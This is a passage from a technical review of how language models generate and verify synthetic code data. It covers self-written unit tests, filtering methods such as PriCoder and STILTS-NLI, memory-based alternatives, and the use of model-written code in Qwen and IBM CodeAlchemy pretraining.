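Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often models' unit tests detect faults in code the models wrote themselves. They had five recent models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write programs for three standard sets of tasks, and for each task kept the wrong program that was hardest to expose. They then asked the same model for unit tests. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the model wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty code, and about 25% when it started afresh with only the task description.

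Even with the better figure, the check in the earlier example would raise purity only from 60% to about 64% if every wrong answer were this hard to expose. But the researchers picked difficult faults on purpose, so f should be lower for a mixed set of answers.

When Konstantinou and colleagues prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 to verify its own tests, it wrote 7,789 of them, compared with 4,374 when it worked from the task description alone, but the larger set caught fewer faults. Both sets ran nearly the same share of the code. The researchers suspect that the difference in faults caught comes from the tests' expected results, though they didn't measure this directly.

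Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) provide similar evidence from real software in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*. They had 11 models write tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs, working from either the faulty or the repaired version of each method. They called a test misguided if the faulty code passed it and the repaired code failed it.

- Of the tests that models wrote from faulty code, 3.84% were misguided and 2.98% exposed the bug.
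- Of the tests that they wrote from repaired code, 0.46% were misguided and 8.51% exposed the bug.

The models that wrote the most useful tests from good code also wrote the most misguided ones from bad code (correlation 0.90). A stronger generator therefore does not protect against this problem and may make it worse.

Zhao and colleagues found a partial fix. They had the model describe what the method was supposed to do, then write the tests from that description without seeing the code. On average, the tests then exposed the bug in 73 methods instead of 45. When the code stayed in the prompt beside the description, the number was only 52. In the loop, the manual already describes what the library should do, and it was written independently of the generator's answer. A developer can have the model write the tests from the manual in a fresh session, without seeing the answer. This won't help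 if the model misreads the question the same way when writing the answer and the tests.

Models did much better in *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), where tests that a model wrote with relevant project material in its prompt detected 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while the existing human-written tests detected 17.2%. The comparison probably overstates the model's advantage, because bugs recorded in a project's history have often got past its existing tests. Still, it suggests that models can do better than their poor results from a bare prompt.

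### Making the tests stronger

A test may be inadequate because its input doesn't trigger a mistake in the code or because its expected result is wrong. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) catalogued 151 errors in tests written by three AI systems, and wrong expected results were one of the most common types. Most of the remedies below address only one of these problems, so it matters which one a developer has.

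The obvious remedy for weak inputs is more tests, but the benefit runs out. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, explain why with a formula from statistics. Let d be the chance that one test exposes a given wrong program, and let c measure how much the tests overlap, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Then n tests are worth only about

n / (1 + (n − 1)·c)

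independent ones. Say d is 0.2 and c is 0.1. Fifty independent tests would catch practically every wrong program, but these fifty are worth about 8.5 and catch 85%. Even an unlimited number is worth only 10 and catches 89%. Ma and colleagues saw this flattening when they ran randomly generated tests on competition problems.

They also had models write complete tests, with inputs and expected results, for some of 1,840 competition problems, each with about 37 wrong solutions that people had submitted. The tests often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong solutions, which means an f above 0.4. The tests caught every wrong solution on fewer than one problem in ten. Their own method, SAGA, gives the model correct and incorrect human solutions to study, and gets the expected results by running a correct one. It caught 90.62% of the wrong solutions, which would bring f down to about 0.1, but it needs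 human solutions, and a new library doesn't come with them.

Using a different model to write the tests may reduce shared mistakes, but it is unclear by how much. Ma and colleagues found that errors in programs written by language models cluster closely together, while human errors are spread widely. Models trained on much the same text may well misread the same questions. Konstantinou and colleagues got a gain from 14% to 25% by using a fresh session with the same model, which shows that a good part of the problem comes from seeing the faulty code. A developer can fix that part without a second model.

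Comparing many solutions can correct wrong expected results. The AlphaCode team created new test inputs by altering existing ones, ran 30 correct solutions on each, and kept an input only if all 30 gave the same output. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) likewise checks outputs against solutions known to be right. In the loop, however, all the solutions come from a model, so agreement shows only that the model is consistent. If the generator answers 3 to the question about round(2.5) 70% of the time, a majority vote would pick that wrong answer. Voting is more useful for finding unclear questions. If half of the solutions to the date question give 2 and half give 3, the question probably needs rewording, and the system can drop it without deciding which answer is right.

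Another approach, mutation testing, makes small changes to a solution presumed correct, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and checks whether the tests fail. Each altered copy is called a mutant. If many mutants pass, the tests are too weak. The method needs no human solutions, so it suits a new library. But it measures only whether the tests detect changes, not whether their expected answers are right. If the date code wrongly returns 2 and its test expects 2, a mutant that returns 3 will fail, and the test will look strong.

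The most detailed measurements of what broken code adds come from He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*. They had GPT-4o produce test inputs for competition problems in three ways: by writing them directly, by writing programs that generate them, and by describing plausible but flawed solutions and writing programs to generate inputs that break those. In every case up to eight human solutions supplied the expected results, so the comparison isolates the quality of the inputs. This table shows purity for programs by Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters:

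| Difficulty of the problem | Inputs written directly | Inputs of all three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 88% | 95% |
| 2 | 44% | 95% |
| 3 | 29% | 71% |
| 4 and above | 8% | 56% |
| Average | 42% | 79% |

Generator programs accounted for about 22 points of the average gain, and inputs aimed at flawed solutions for about 15. The share of right programs that passed stayed near 92%, so the stricter tests rejected almost no additional right programs. The purity formula predicts the drop towards the bottom of the table, because a small model gets few of the hardest problems right. Preparing the tests cost $0.23 a problem on average. At that rate a million pairs would cost $230,000, several times what Niklaus and colleagues' calculations imply for writing 486 billion tokens, though prices have fallen since.

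*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a method that builds tests from faulty programs and groups them by which programs each one rejects, so that the final set covers different errors instead of repeating the same one. *HarnessLLM* (2025) describes a way to avoid wrong expected results by having the model write a program that checks the output instead of stating the output. For example, a checker for a sorting function can confirm that the result is in order and contains the same items without anyone working out the sorted list. The model still has to know what a correct result looks like. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, concluded that expected results remain a central problem because they can match the output of faulty code.

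### Whether checked data teaches a model more

High purity is worth the effort only if a model learns more from clean data. Haluptzok and colleagues ran an early controlled test of this. They avoided misread questions by writing the questions in Python instead of English. Each question is a puzzle, a function that takes a proposed answer and returns True if the answer is right. One of the simplest returns True for a number that gives 174,653 when 50,000 is added to it. The interpreter checks a solution by running it and passing the result to the puzzle.

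The procedure has four steps:

1. Show a model a sample from 155 puzzles written by people and have it write new ones. Discard duplicates, invalid puzzles and trivial ones, such as those that any of a short list of simple values solves. This removed about half.
2. Have the model attempt each remaining puzzle 128 times.
3. Run every attempt with a one-second limit, and keep up to eight correct solutions per puzzle, choosing the shortest.
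4. Fine-tune a model on the puzzles and solutions that are left.

They built sets of a million pairs this way with Codex, a large OpenAI model for code, and with three sizes of GPT-Neo, a much smaller open model. They also built a set from Codex without step 3. Then they fine-tuned the largest GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, on each set and tested it on 228 other puzzles written by people. The score is the share of puzzles that at least one of 100 attempts solved.

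| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| Checked solutions to the human training puzzles only (635 solutions) | 10.5% |
| Checked, from GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters | 15.4% |
| Checked, from GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion | 18.9% |
| Checked, from GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion | 20.6% |
| Unchecked, from Codex | 21.5% |
| Checked, from Codex | 38.2% |

Training on unchecked data from Codex nearly tripled GPT-Neo's score, and checking that data with an interpreter nearly doubled it again. GPT-Neo's own checked data worked almost as well as unchecked data from Codex, a far stronger model, so here checking helped about as much as using the better generator. Even data from a model a twentieth the size of GPT-Neo doubled the score once the interpreter had removed the wrong solutions.

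The check removed errors, but it also removed every puzzle the model couldn't solve. These were mostly the longer ones, so the checked set was easier too, which complicates the comparison. The test favoured the method as well, since its puzzles had the same format as the training data. Haluptzok and colleagues expected that training only on puzzles would damage a model's English. After a first round of fine-tuning, the GPT-Neo models wrote a second, much larger set, but the extra gain was small.

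The interpreter also checked only the code. One generated puzzle asked for triangles with a perimeter of 5 but called the perimeter "side", and some of the comments in the generated code were wrong. Pairs written from a manual are largely natural-language text, so this weakness would matter more in the loop than it did with puzzles.

A more recent experiment by He and colleagues gave a less clear result. They had Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, answer 4,989 programming problems several times, and used tests to sort the answers into passing and failing. They then fine-tuned the same model on one passing answer per problem, one failing answer, or one picked at random, and tested each version on 105 new problems. With ten attempts at each problem, the three versions ranked as one would expect. The one trained on passing answers solved 60.0%, the one trained on random answers 57.1%,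 and the one trained on failing answers 54.9%, compared with 56.2% for the original model. But with a single attempt, all three did worse than the original's 38.5%, and the version trained on failing answers (34.0%) beat the one trained on random answers (32.8%) by little more than one problem.

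## Two complete cases, from a manual to a trained model

The experiments on checking started from puzzles or competition problems rather than a manual. In 2026, two projects started from the documentation of unfamiliar software and trained a model to use it. PriCoder is a method for teaching a model a Python library it has never seen, and STILTS-NLI turns plain English requests into commands for an astronomy program. Both projects wrote examples, checked them and trained on them once, mostly by fine-tuning.

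### Why PriCoder trains the model

PriCoder is mainly used for a company's internal libraries, which no public corpus contains. The usual remedy is retrieval, a search that adds the relevant documentation to the prompt. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) first measured how well retrieval could work with a perfect search, by giving models the signature and description of exactly the functions each task needed. The main measure was pass@1, the share of tasks for which a single generated program passes all the tests. On tasks for numba-cuda, a library for running Python on NVIDIA's graphics chips, the documentation raised Llama 3.1 8B only from 8.1% to 13.1%. The 70-billion-parameter version went from 35.9% to 44.2%.

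In one failed case, the task was to multiply every element of an array by a number. According to the documentation in the prompt, at least one input to the library's multiply function had to be the library's own kind of array. The prompt also described the function that converts ordinary data into such an array. The model skipped the conversion, and the program crashed.

If reading about a function isn't enough, the model needs examples to practise on, and few exist for an internal or new library. One solution is to have a strong model write them from the documentation. The team tried this with DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, on ndonnx, a library for building array calculations in a standard format for machine-learning models. They put the library's complete documentation in the prompt and asked for 200 pairs of programming tasks and solutions.

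In 46% of the pairs the code had obvious runtime errors, often because it called functions that don't exist or misused real ones. So p in the purity formula was at most 0.54, and lower if any of the programs that ran gave wrong results. The examples were also too easy. In 74% of them the code used fewer than four functions, while the tasks that programmers later wrote to test ndonnx needed 4.6 functions on average.

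### How PriCoder writes and filters examples

PriCoder builds up from simple examples to harder ones:

1. Pick one to five functions from the library, favouring those that few examples use so far. Give the model their documentation and have it write a task and a solution.
2. Run the pair through three filters and discard it if it fails any of them.
3. Once there is a stock of accepted pairs, pick two or three and have the model merge them into a single task that needs several functions. Filter the new pair in the same way and add it to the stock.
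4. Stop when the stock is large enough. The team collected 20,000 pairs for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda, a third of them from step 1 and the rest from step 3.
5. Fine-tune a model to write the solution when given only the task, without the documentation.

The preference in step 1 comes from a sampling weight. If c accepted pairs already use a function, its weight is

1 / (c + 1)^α

with α set to 0.7. An unused function has a weight of 1, a function in nine pairs has 0.2, and one in 99 pairs has 0.04. Because c counts only accepted pairs, a function that the model keeps getting wrong retains a high weight, and the generator keeps coming back to it. This partly offsets the loss of hard material that any strict check causes. The exact value of α matters little. Raising it from 0, which gives every function the same chance, to 0.7 improved pass@5 (the share of tasks that at least one of five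 attempts solves) from 62.3% to 64.9%, and larger values changed it by less than a point.

The first filter is a parser. The second runs the solution in a sandbox, where it must pass at least three unit tests written by the generator. The third is a model judge, which checks whether the task is realistic and clear and whether the solution does what the task asks. Step 3 uses only pairs that pass all three filters, because a call to an invented function in one pair could otherwise spread into every pair that the generator merges from it.

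This table shows how many ndonnx pairs passed the filters when three small models generated them. Each of the first three percentages is a share of the pairs that reached that filter.

| Generator | Parser | Own tests | Judge | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 97.9% | 43.7% | 97.6% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 85.6% | 14.9% | 98.0% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.2% | 21.3% | 96.0% | 17% |

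Running the code did nearly all the work. At these rates DeepSeek-Coder had to write about 160,000 pairs to keep 20,000.

Zhang and colleagues audited the judge by having people read 100 pairs it had accepted and 100 it had rejected. Of the accepted pairs, 99 were valid, and 86 of the rejected pairs had real flaws. Combined with the judge's acceptance rates, these figures imply that about 96–97% of the pairs were valid before the judge filtered them.

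That is surprisingly good for tests that a small model wrote for its own code about a library it didn't know. One likely reason is that the model also wrote the tasks, so it couldn't misread somebody else's question and could choose tasks it was able to solve. But the audit probably also overstates the quality of the data. The tests ran only 56–59% of the lines in the solutions, and a person reading a program can easily miss a bug that shows up only on unusual input.

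### What the trained models could do

Five experienced programmers wrote 169 test tasks for ndonnx and 187 for numba-cuda, each with about nine unit tests. Both libraries first appeared in 2024, and the three small models started with little knowledge of them. The best model gave a function's exact signature correctly 0.2% of the time for ndonnx and 7.3% for numba-cuda. Each model trained on pairs it had written itself, so the knowledge did not come from a stronger model. This makes the experiment closer to the loop than most work on synthetic data.

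The table gives pass@1. "Documentation" means that the prompt included the descriptions of exactly the functions needed.

| Model and library | Untrained | Untrained, with documentation | Trained | Trained, with documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ndonnx | 23.4% | 52.6% | 48.0% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek, ndonnx | 20.4% | 38.1% | 48.2% | 55.4% |
| Llama, ndonnx | 15.9% | 30.4% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
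| Qwen, numba-cuda | 16.0% | 25.0% | 35.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek, numba-cuda | 10.6% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 28.7% |
| Llama, numba-cuda | 8.1% | 13.1% | 23.6% | 27.8% |

The untrained models scored above zero because standard Python code can solve some of the tasks without the library. Training beat perfect documentation in five of the six cases, and combining the two did best in all six. Real search systems did much worse than perfect documentation. The three tested found between 4% and 23% of the functions a task needed, and some made the model perform worse than it did with no documentation.

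The gain came from learning the library, not from getting used to the style of the tasks. After training on the numba-cuda pairs, Qwen scored 23.6% on the ndonnx test, practically the same as without training. Training on the ndonnx pairs cut the share of ndonnx calls to nonexistent functions from 26% to 4%, averaged over the three models. The team also tried training on the library's source code, pairing each function's description with its code. This was worse than no training, and Qwen's score on numba-cuda dropped from 16.0% to 2.4%. Yang and colleagues had seen a milder version of the same problem when they trained a model on raw documents.

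DeepSeek's pass@5 on ndonnx kept rising with more data, from 33.3% without training to 50.6% with 1,000 pairs, 61.5% with 10,000 and 68.5% with 40,000. The pairs also helped models that hadn't written them. Qwen's pairs raised a 14-billion-parameter model of the same family from 24.6% to 53.2%, and Llama learned slightly more from Qwen's pairs than from its own. This is encouraging for the loop, which relies on one model's text being useful to a later and perhaps larger one. The finding doesn't fit well with the result for Active Reading, where models learned most from text written by a model of their own size, but the experiments differ in too many ways to say why.

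Training on one library can damage other skills. On HumanEval and a similar set of Python problems called MBPP, Qwen's and Llama's scores changed by +0.4 to −2.6 points, and DeepSeek's fell by up to 6.4. Zhang and colleagues compare this with retrieval, which lowered the models' scores by 8 to 32 points on the same problems. But the retrieval test added documentation for ndonnx or numba-cuda to every prompt, even when the question was about dictionaries. The researchers call it a stress test, and a real coding assistant could choose not to search. They also trained a separate model for each library, so the side effects of training one model on several libraries are unknown.

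### What the filters were worth

To separate the effects of the method's parts, the team trained Qwen on equally large sets of pairs from simpler versions of the method. In the "direct" version, the model wrote pairs with the complete documentation in the prompt, as in the pilot. In the "stepwise" version, it used the sampling weights and merging. The last column is pass@1 on HumanEval after training on the numba-cuda pairs.

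| Training data | ndonnx | numba-cuda | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 16.0% | 85.4% |
| Direct, no filters | 33.0% | 17.9% | 82.5% |
| Direct, with filters | 44.9% | 32.6% | 84.6% |
| Stepwise, no filters | 43.9% | 28.5% | 82.1% |
| Stepwise, with filters (PriCoder) | 48.0% | 35.6% | 84.0% |

Filtering the stepwise pairs added only 4 points on ndonnx and 7 on numba-cuda. Going by Qwen's pass rate of 42%, more than half of the unfiltered pairs were probably faulty, yet training on the unfiltered pairs produced most of the improvement. A program that crashes on its last line may still show the correct names and arguments of several other functions, which could explain why a model learns so much from faulty pairs. The faulty pairs did harm elsewhere, since the drop on HumanEval was more than twice as large without the filters.

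For the direct pairs, the filters added 12 and 15 points. Besides removing errors, they raised the number of ndonnx functions used in the set from 72 to all 179, so some of the gain must come from wider coverage.

For ndonnx, the whole process took 125 to 219 GPU hours per model, almost all spent on writing and filtering. At $3 an hour, that costs $375–$660 for 20,000 pairs, or two to three cents each.

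### STILTS-NLI and the commands that looked convincing

STILTS is a set of command-line tools that astronomers use to process large tables, such as catalogues of stars. Its syntax is hard for newcomers. For example, to keep only the rows where the column MAG_u exceeds 10, a user has to put the condition inside two layers of quotation marks. *STILTS-NLI* (Shaw, Fotopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that runs on a laptop and writes such commands from a plain-language request.

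The manual describes every option in detail but contains only about 150 example commands. The researchers covered only 12 of the 49 STILTS tasks and tried several models as generators. Models from before August 2025 often invented syntax, such as NULL(MAG) where STILTS expects NULL_MAG. When asked for more than 20 examples at a time, newer models wrote a Python script that cycled through the options. The script covered the options well, but the English requests no longer sounded like something a person would type. The team settled on NotebookLM, a Google service that answers from documents the user uploads. They gave it the whole manual, repeatedly asked for 100 more examples, and ended up with 7,270 pairs of request and command.

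The team mainly used STILTS's own syntax checker, and searched separately for invented functions because the checker doesn't look inside quoted operations. Together these checks flagged 3,056 pairs, or 42%. The team removed 1,042 of them and lists the other 2,014 as fixed, which left 6,228 pairs in total. Many faults had the same cause, such as a missing inner pair of quotation marks, so a search pattern could find and repair them together.

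By contrast, the check did almost nothing for the plotting pairs, which make up 15% of the final training set. To validate a plotting command, the checker needed a data file with the right columns, and the researchers had no practical way to create files for so many different commands. They kept nearly all of these pairs because the commands "look convincing", and they advise users to treat the model's plotting commands as a first attempt. The list of fixed pairs includes 921 for plotting, so nearly half of the pairs on the list were probably never repaired.

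The team also kept some commands they knew would fail. For a search within 20 arcminutes, the generator often wrote the radius as 20/60, but STILTS needs a plain number of degrees and doesn't do the division. Without these examples, the trained model copied the user's number whatever its unit. A script could have replaced each fraction with its value, but then the model would have had to learn to do the division itself.

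Passing showed only that a pair's command was valid. The researchers looked through the data but did not systematically check whether each command did what the request asked. PriCoder's approach suggests a partial remedy, in which the generator writes a small table for each command so that a program can run the command and examine the output.

Shaw and colleagues then trained two versions of Google's Gemma, with 2 and 27 billion parameters. They first continued pretraining both models with one pass over the manual, which took about two minutes for the small model and five for the large one. They then fine-tuned both on 5,606 of the pairs. They did not train a version without the pass over the manual, so their results don't show whether that pass helped. The earlier results with raw documents suggest that a single pass does little.

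On the 622 held-back pairs, the small model's commands had an average similarity of 0.91 to the expected ones, where 1 means identical, and the large model's averaged 0.89. This score mostly measures resemblance, so a command with one wrong function name would score high and still fail. In a more useful test, the researchers checked whether each model's commands for four new requests were valid and did the job. The small model got all four right, Gemini 2.5 Pro three, and the free version of GPT-5 two. Four requests are far too few to rank models, and none of them came with the manual, so an astronomer who gives a large model the relevant page might do just as well as with the small one.

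### Training compared with retrieval and memory

A model can use synthetic pairs without training on them. For each test task, Zhang and colleagues searched PriCoder's training set for the four most similar pairs and put them in the prompt of a model that had not been trained on the set. Qwen, the stronger model, solved 41.9% of the ndonnx tasks and 31.0% of the numba-cuda tasks. These improvements were about three quarters of what it gained from training on the whole set. Llama got 38% of its training gain on ndonnx and 59% on numba-cuda.

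*NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that worked on cyclopts, tested the same Qwen model on 1,670 tasks, each built around a single function that the model couldn't use unaided. The model solved 43.0% of the tasks with the function's signature in the prompt, 67.2% with usage examples instead, and 71.4% with everything, including the source code. PriCoder's "perfect documentation" had signatures and descriptions but no examples, so results with it understate what a good prompt can do.

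The number of unfamiliar functions in a task probably matters as well. Qwen with documentation solved 71% of these tasks, but 53% of PriCoder's ndonnx tasks, which need an average of 4.6 functions, and 25% of its numba-cuda tasks, which need an average of 6.7. The tests aren't equivalent, because NovelAPIBench checks the call to the new function and not the program's final output. Still, the results suggest that a prompt with documentation is enough for one new function and that training becomes more useful when a task combines several.

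Search is a weak point. When Liu and colleagues replaced the right documentation with the top five search results, Qwen's score fell from 71.4% to 51.0%. Even on tasks where the search had found the right function, the score fell by 6.4 points, perhaps because the results were incomplete or the other functions distracted the model.

In another experiment, the model was fine-tuned on some functions and tested on others. Its score rose from 71.3% to 82.8% with documentation in the prompt, but without documentation it solved only 2.3%. Fine-tuning can therefore improve a model's ability to follow documentation in general, but the facts about a new function still have to come from the prompt or from training examples that use it.

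Earlier studies had reached different conclusions about fine-tuning. *Gorilla* (2023) reported that a fine-tuned model wrote API calls more accurately than models with retrieval, and that a poor search system could mislead a model. *FineTuneBench* (2024) reported that commercial fine-tuning services taught new information badly, with an average accuracy of 37% on questions that required the models to generalise.

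A third option is to store what a model learns in a searchable memory and leave the model unchanged. *Learning from Execution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes MemCoder, which runs each program the model writes and keeps a lesson from the result. If the program passes its tests, MemCoder saves the code. If it fails, a language model works out which function the program misused and writes a short guideline. The memory has separate entries for single functions, for pairs of functions that work together and for whole tasks, and MemCoder adds the relevant ones to later prompts. In one example, the memory had recorded that raw data must first be converted to an ndonnx array, the same step that the model in the PriCoder team's example skipped even though it had been given the rule.

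Li and colleagues tested MemCoder on the same ndonnx and numba-cuda tasks. Adding MemCoder to existing search systems raised pass@1 by an average of 18.4 points across five models. With the best search system, Qwen reached 51.4% on ndonnx and 35.0% on numba-cuda, close to PriCoder's 48.0% and 35.6%.

MemCoder and PriCoder scored about the same, but MemCoder had an important advantage. Its feedback came from the test tasks' own unit tests, which people had written or reviewed and which PriCoder never saw. The model also worked through the tasks one after another, so lessons from earlier tasks helped with later ones. On numba-cuda, for example, Llama scored 46.0% with MemCoder, almost twice its score with PriCoder, but only 15.9% when the researchers removed the memory of whole tasks. Some lessons were also wrong: when the researchers checked 150 memory updates by hand, they found 80.8% accurate,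 and only 70% of the guidelines about whole tasks were correct.

A cleaner comparison comes from Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SE-Bench*, who made a library that no model could know. They took 268 functions from NumPy, a popular Python library for numerical work, and gave them nonsense names, so that mean became kocito. Models could practise with the documentation but had to take the test without it. This table shows the average scores on tasks that need one function:

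| Method | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (a method called Expel) | 47.1% | 39.4% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 39.6% | 25.1% | 16.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 54.4% | 43.1% | 21.9% |

Memory beat plain fine-tuning at every model size. Only fine-tuning combined with reinforcement learning beat memory, and it did so in the two larger models. On tasks that combined several functions, no method scored above 18%. Reinforcement learning on its own scored zero, even when the model had the documentation while it practised. The usual reinforcement learning algorithm limits how far one update can raise the probability of a word, and Yuan and colleagues found that this limit was enough to stop the model from learning the new names.

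Their fine-tuning worked only when they removed the documentation from the training text. When the documentation stayed in, the models scored zero on the test, apparently because they had learned to look the names up instead of remembering them. PriCoder also leaves the documentation out, and anyone who adds such pairs to a corpus should do the same. They also found that the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 39.6% to 22.5% when it trained on tasks and tests that it had written itself.

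Memory is more practical for a library that changes every month, because a developer can delete an outdated entry but can't easily remove a fact from a trained model. A developer could also use both approaches. The programs that MemCoder saves have already passed their tests, so they could go into prompts now and into a later corpus.

### From one fine-tuned model to the next pretraining run

Neither PriCoder nor STILTS-NLI put its pairs into the pretraining corpus of a new model, so their results may not carry over to that setting. PriCoder's models saw 20,000 pairs about one library in a training stage that contained nothing else. If each pair were 500 tokens long, they would make up less than a millionth of a corpus the size of Llama 3's. Much milder dilution hurt recall in Lin and colleagues' experiments. A developer would probably need to use many more pairs per library, repeat them,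 or add them in a later stage of continued pretraining.

The trained models were also never used to generate data. A Qwen model that has learned ndonnx should get a larger share of its pairs through the filters than the untrained model's 42%, so a second round would take less compute. Its remaining mistakes might also pass the tests more often, as GPT-4's did on HumanEval. Zhang and colleagues repeated the process four times with different random seeds and got nearly the same scores, but every repeat started from the untrained model.

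## How developers have put synthetic code into pretraining

PriCoder and STILTS-NLI used their pairs mostly in a small, late stage of training. Developers of larger models put model-written code into pretraining, sometimes hundreds of billions of tokens of it, but usually publish less about it than a research team would. They tend to name the generator and the amount, but few train a second model without the synthetic text, so its effect is often unclear.

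### The Qwen models

The closest documented match to the loop is Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models that Alibaba released in 2024. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers used an earlier model, CodeQwen1.5, to write large synthetic datasets. To guard against invented content, they ran the code and kept only the code that executed. They added it to a corpus of about 5.5 trillion tokens and continued pretraining Alibaba's general Qwen2.5 models on that corpus, completing one round of the loop.

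Their three-sentence account of this step omits the number of synthetic tokens, the share of programs that failed to run, the scores of a model trained without the synthetic data, and whether CodeQwen1.5 worked from documentation. The check was also weak, because code can run without an error and still give the wrong result.

The team did measure the value of human-written explanatory text. They collected documentation, tutorials and blog posts about code from the web and filtered them in four stages with small classifiers. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on HumanEval and MBPP rose from 41.6% to 46.8%.

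Alibaba's team then used Qwen2.5-Coder, which had itself trained on text written by CodeQwen1.5, to help write Qwen3's pretraining corpus. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen2.5-Coder, the general Qwen2.5 and a maths version wrote trillions of the corpus's 36 trillion tokens. The synthetic text included textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code snippets. The report's passage about this text doesn't mention any checks.

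The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a step that looks even more like the loop. Qwen3-Coder, a 480-billion-parameter model, read pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and wrote several questions and answers about each. The questions had to make sense without the page and get progressively harder. The report doesn't mention checking these pairs with tools either. The same model also produced records of AI agents working through programming tasks in environments where they could run code. The new model did better on tests of repairing real software as the team used more of this agent data, but that result doesn't show whether the question-and-answer pairs helped.

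At least three times, an earlier Qwen model has written part of the training text for a later one. Text from an earlier model seems unlikely to do obvious damage when developers mix it with plenty of other data. The reports can't show much more than that, because the corpora also changed in many other ways. Qwen3's corpus, for example, covered 119 languages instead of 29.

### Five kinds of data in CodeAlchemy

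The fullest public account of synthetic code for pretraining comes from IBM. *CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, June 2026) describes a dataset of about 500 billion tokens, plus 350 billion tokens of the generators' reasoning. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b generated the data, and IBM trained a much smaller model of its own on it. This is distillation from another company's models, so the generators' output doesn't feed into the pretraining of their own successors.

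CodeAlchemy's seeds were public source files in 15 languages. A model scored each file's quality from 0 to 10, and the scores helped determine which files each method used. The scoring prompt assigned 0 to files that contain only documentation. In one collection, 5.7 million of the 6.4 million files in Markdown, the format of many software manuals, got a 0. CodeAlchemy's evidence is therefore about text that a model writes from code, and only indirectly about text written from manuals.

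| Kind of data | Tokens | What decided whether an example stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten source files | 112 billion | No check on each rewritten file |
| Programming questions and answers | 13 billion | The code had to run correctly in a sandbox |
| Developer tasks, such as debugging a file | 207 billion | A model scored the request |
| Conversations that extend those tasks | 150 billion | No further check |
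| Execution traces | 7 billion | Three runs had to give the same output |

Only the questions and answers and the traces went through a sandbox. Together they make up about 4% of the tokens.

Gupta and colleagues wrote five templates by hand for the questions and answers, modelled on well-known programming tests, and gave the generator, gpt-oss, five or six examples of each. It then wrote new problems inspired by a given Python file. Running the code removed about 28% of the pairs, leaving 22 million. PriCoder's filters removed between 58% and 87% of the pairs from its three generators. The difference is plausible because gpt-oss was writing general exercises, while PriCoder's models were writing about a library that was largely unfamiliar to them.

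The developer tasks were made without running the code. For each of 12.6 million files, the generator wrote 10 to 15 requests that a programmer might make, answered them and then wrote harder versions, which produced 265 million request-answer pairs. The model then scored the requests for validity, difficulty and training value, and Gupta and colleagues kept 62 million pairs (23%). Because the model scored only the requests, a sensible request with a wrong answer could pass as easily as one with a right answer.

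The execution traces come closest to the correction of the round(2.5) answer, where a program replaced the model's 3 with the value Python printed. A trace is a record of what a program does as it runs:

1. The generator rewrites a source file so that it prints its internal state at 15 to 25 points, such as the value of a variable or which branch it took.
2. The generator writes a script with three to five different inputs.
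3. A sandbox installs the libraries that the program needs, and then cuts off the network.
4. The program runs three times with the same random seed. The system discards it if the traces are empty or differ between runs.

The model writes the program, but the answer comes from running it, so the model's misunderstanding of the code can't make the answer wrong. A result that depends on the random seed would still pass, because all three runs use the same seed. Each file could use at most 30 seconds of processor time. Of 4 million files, 1.3 million remained, a loss of about two thirds, although Gupta and colleagues report about 75%. The remaining files use 5,430 libraries, but the prompt allowed only popular ones so that more programs would run. A newly released library would probably have been left out.

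### Why rewritten code lost half of one test

Gupta and colleagues tested the data on a 3-billion-parameter model already pretrained on 12 trillion tokens. They continued its pretraining on 100 billion tokens of one mixture at a time. The table shows pass@1. "Raw" code is code as programmers published it.

| Training mixture | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 28.7% | 58.7% |
| Rewritten code | 40.9% | 5.6% |
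| Half raw, half rewritten | 30.5% | 60.3% |
| Rewritten code and some of the questions and answers | 51.2% | 33.3% |
| All five kinds, no raw code | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| All five kinds, 10% raw code | 39.6% | 45.2% |
| All five kinds, 20% raw code | 40.2% | 52.9% |

Training on rewritten code raised the model's HumanEval score by 12 points but wiped out nearly all of its score on MBPP. The MBPP score fell because many of the benchmark's functions have irregular names such as is_Power_Of_Two, while the rewriting prompt specified each language's official style, which in Python means is_power_of_two. A model trained only on code in the official style uses the regular name, so the test program calls a function that doesn't exist and the answer fails even if its logic is right.

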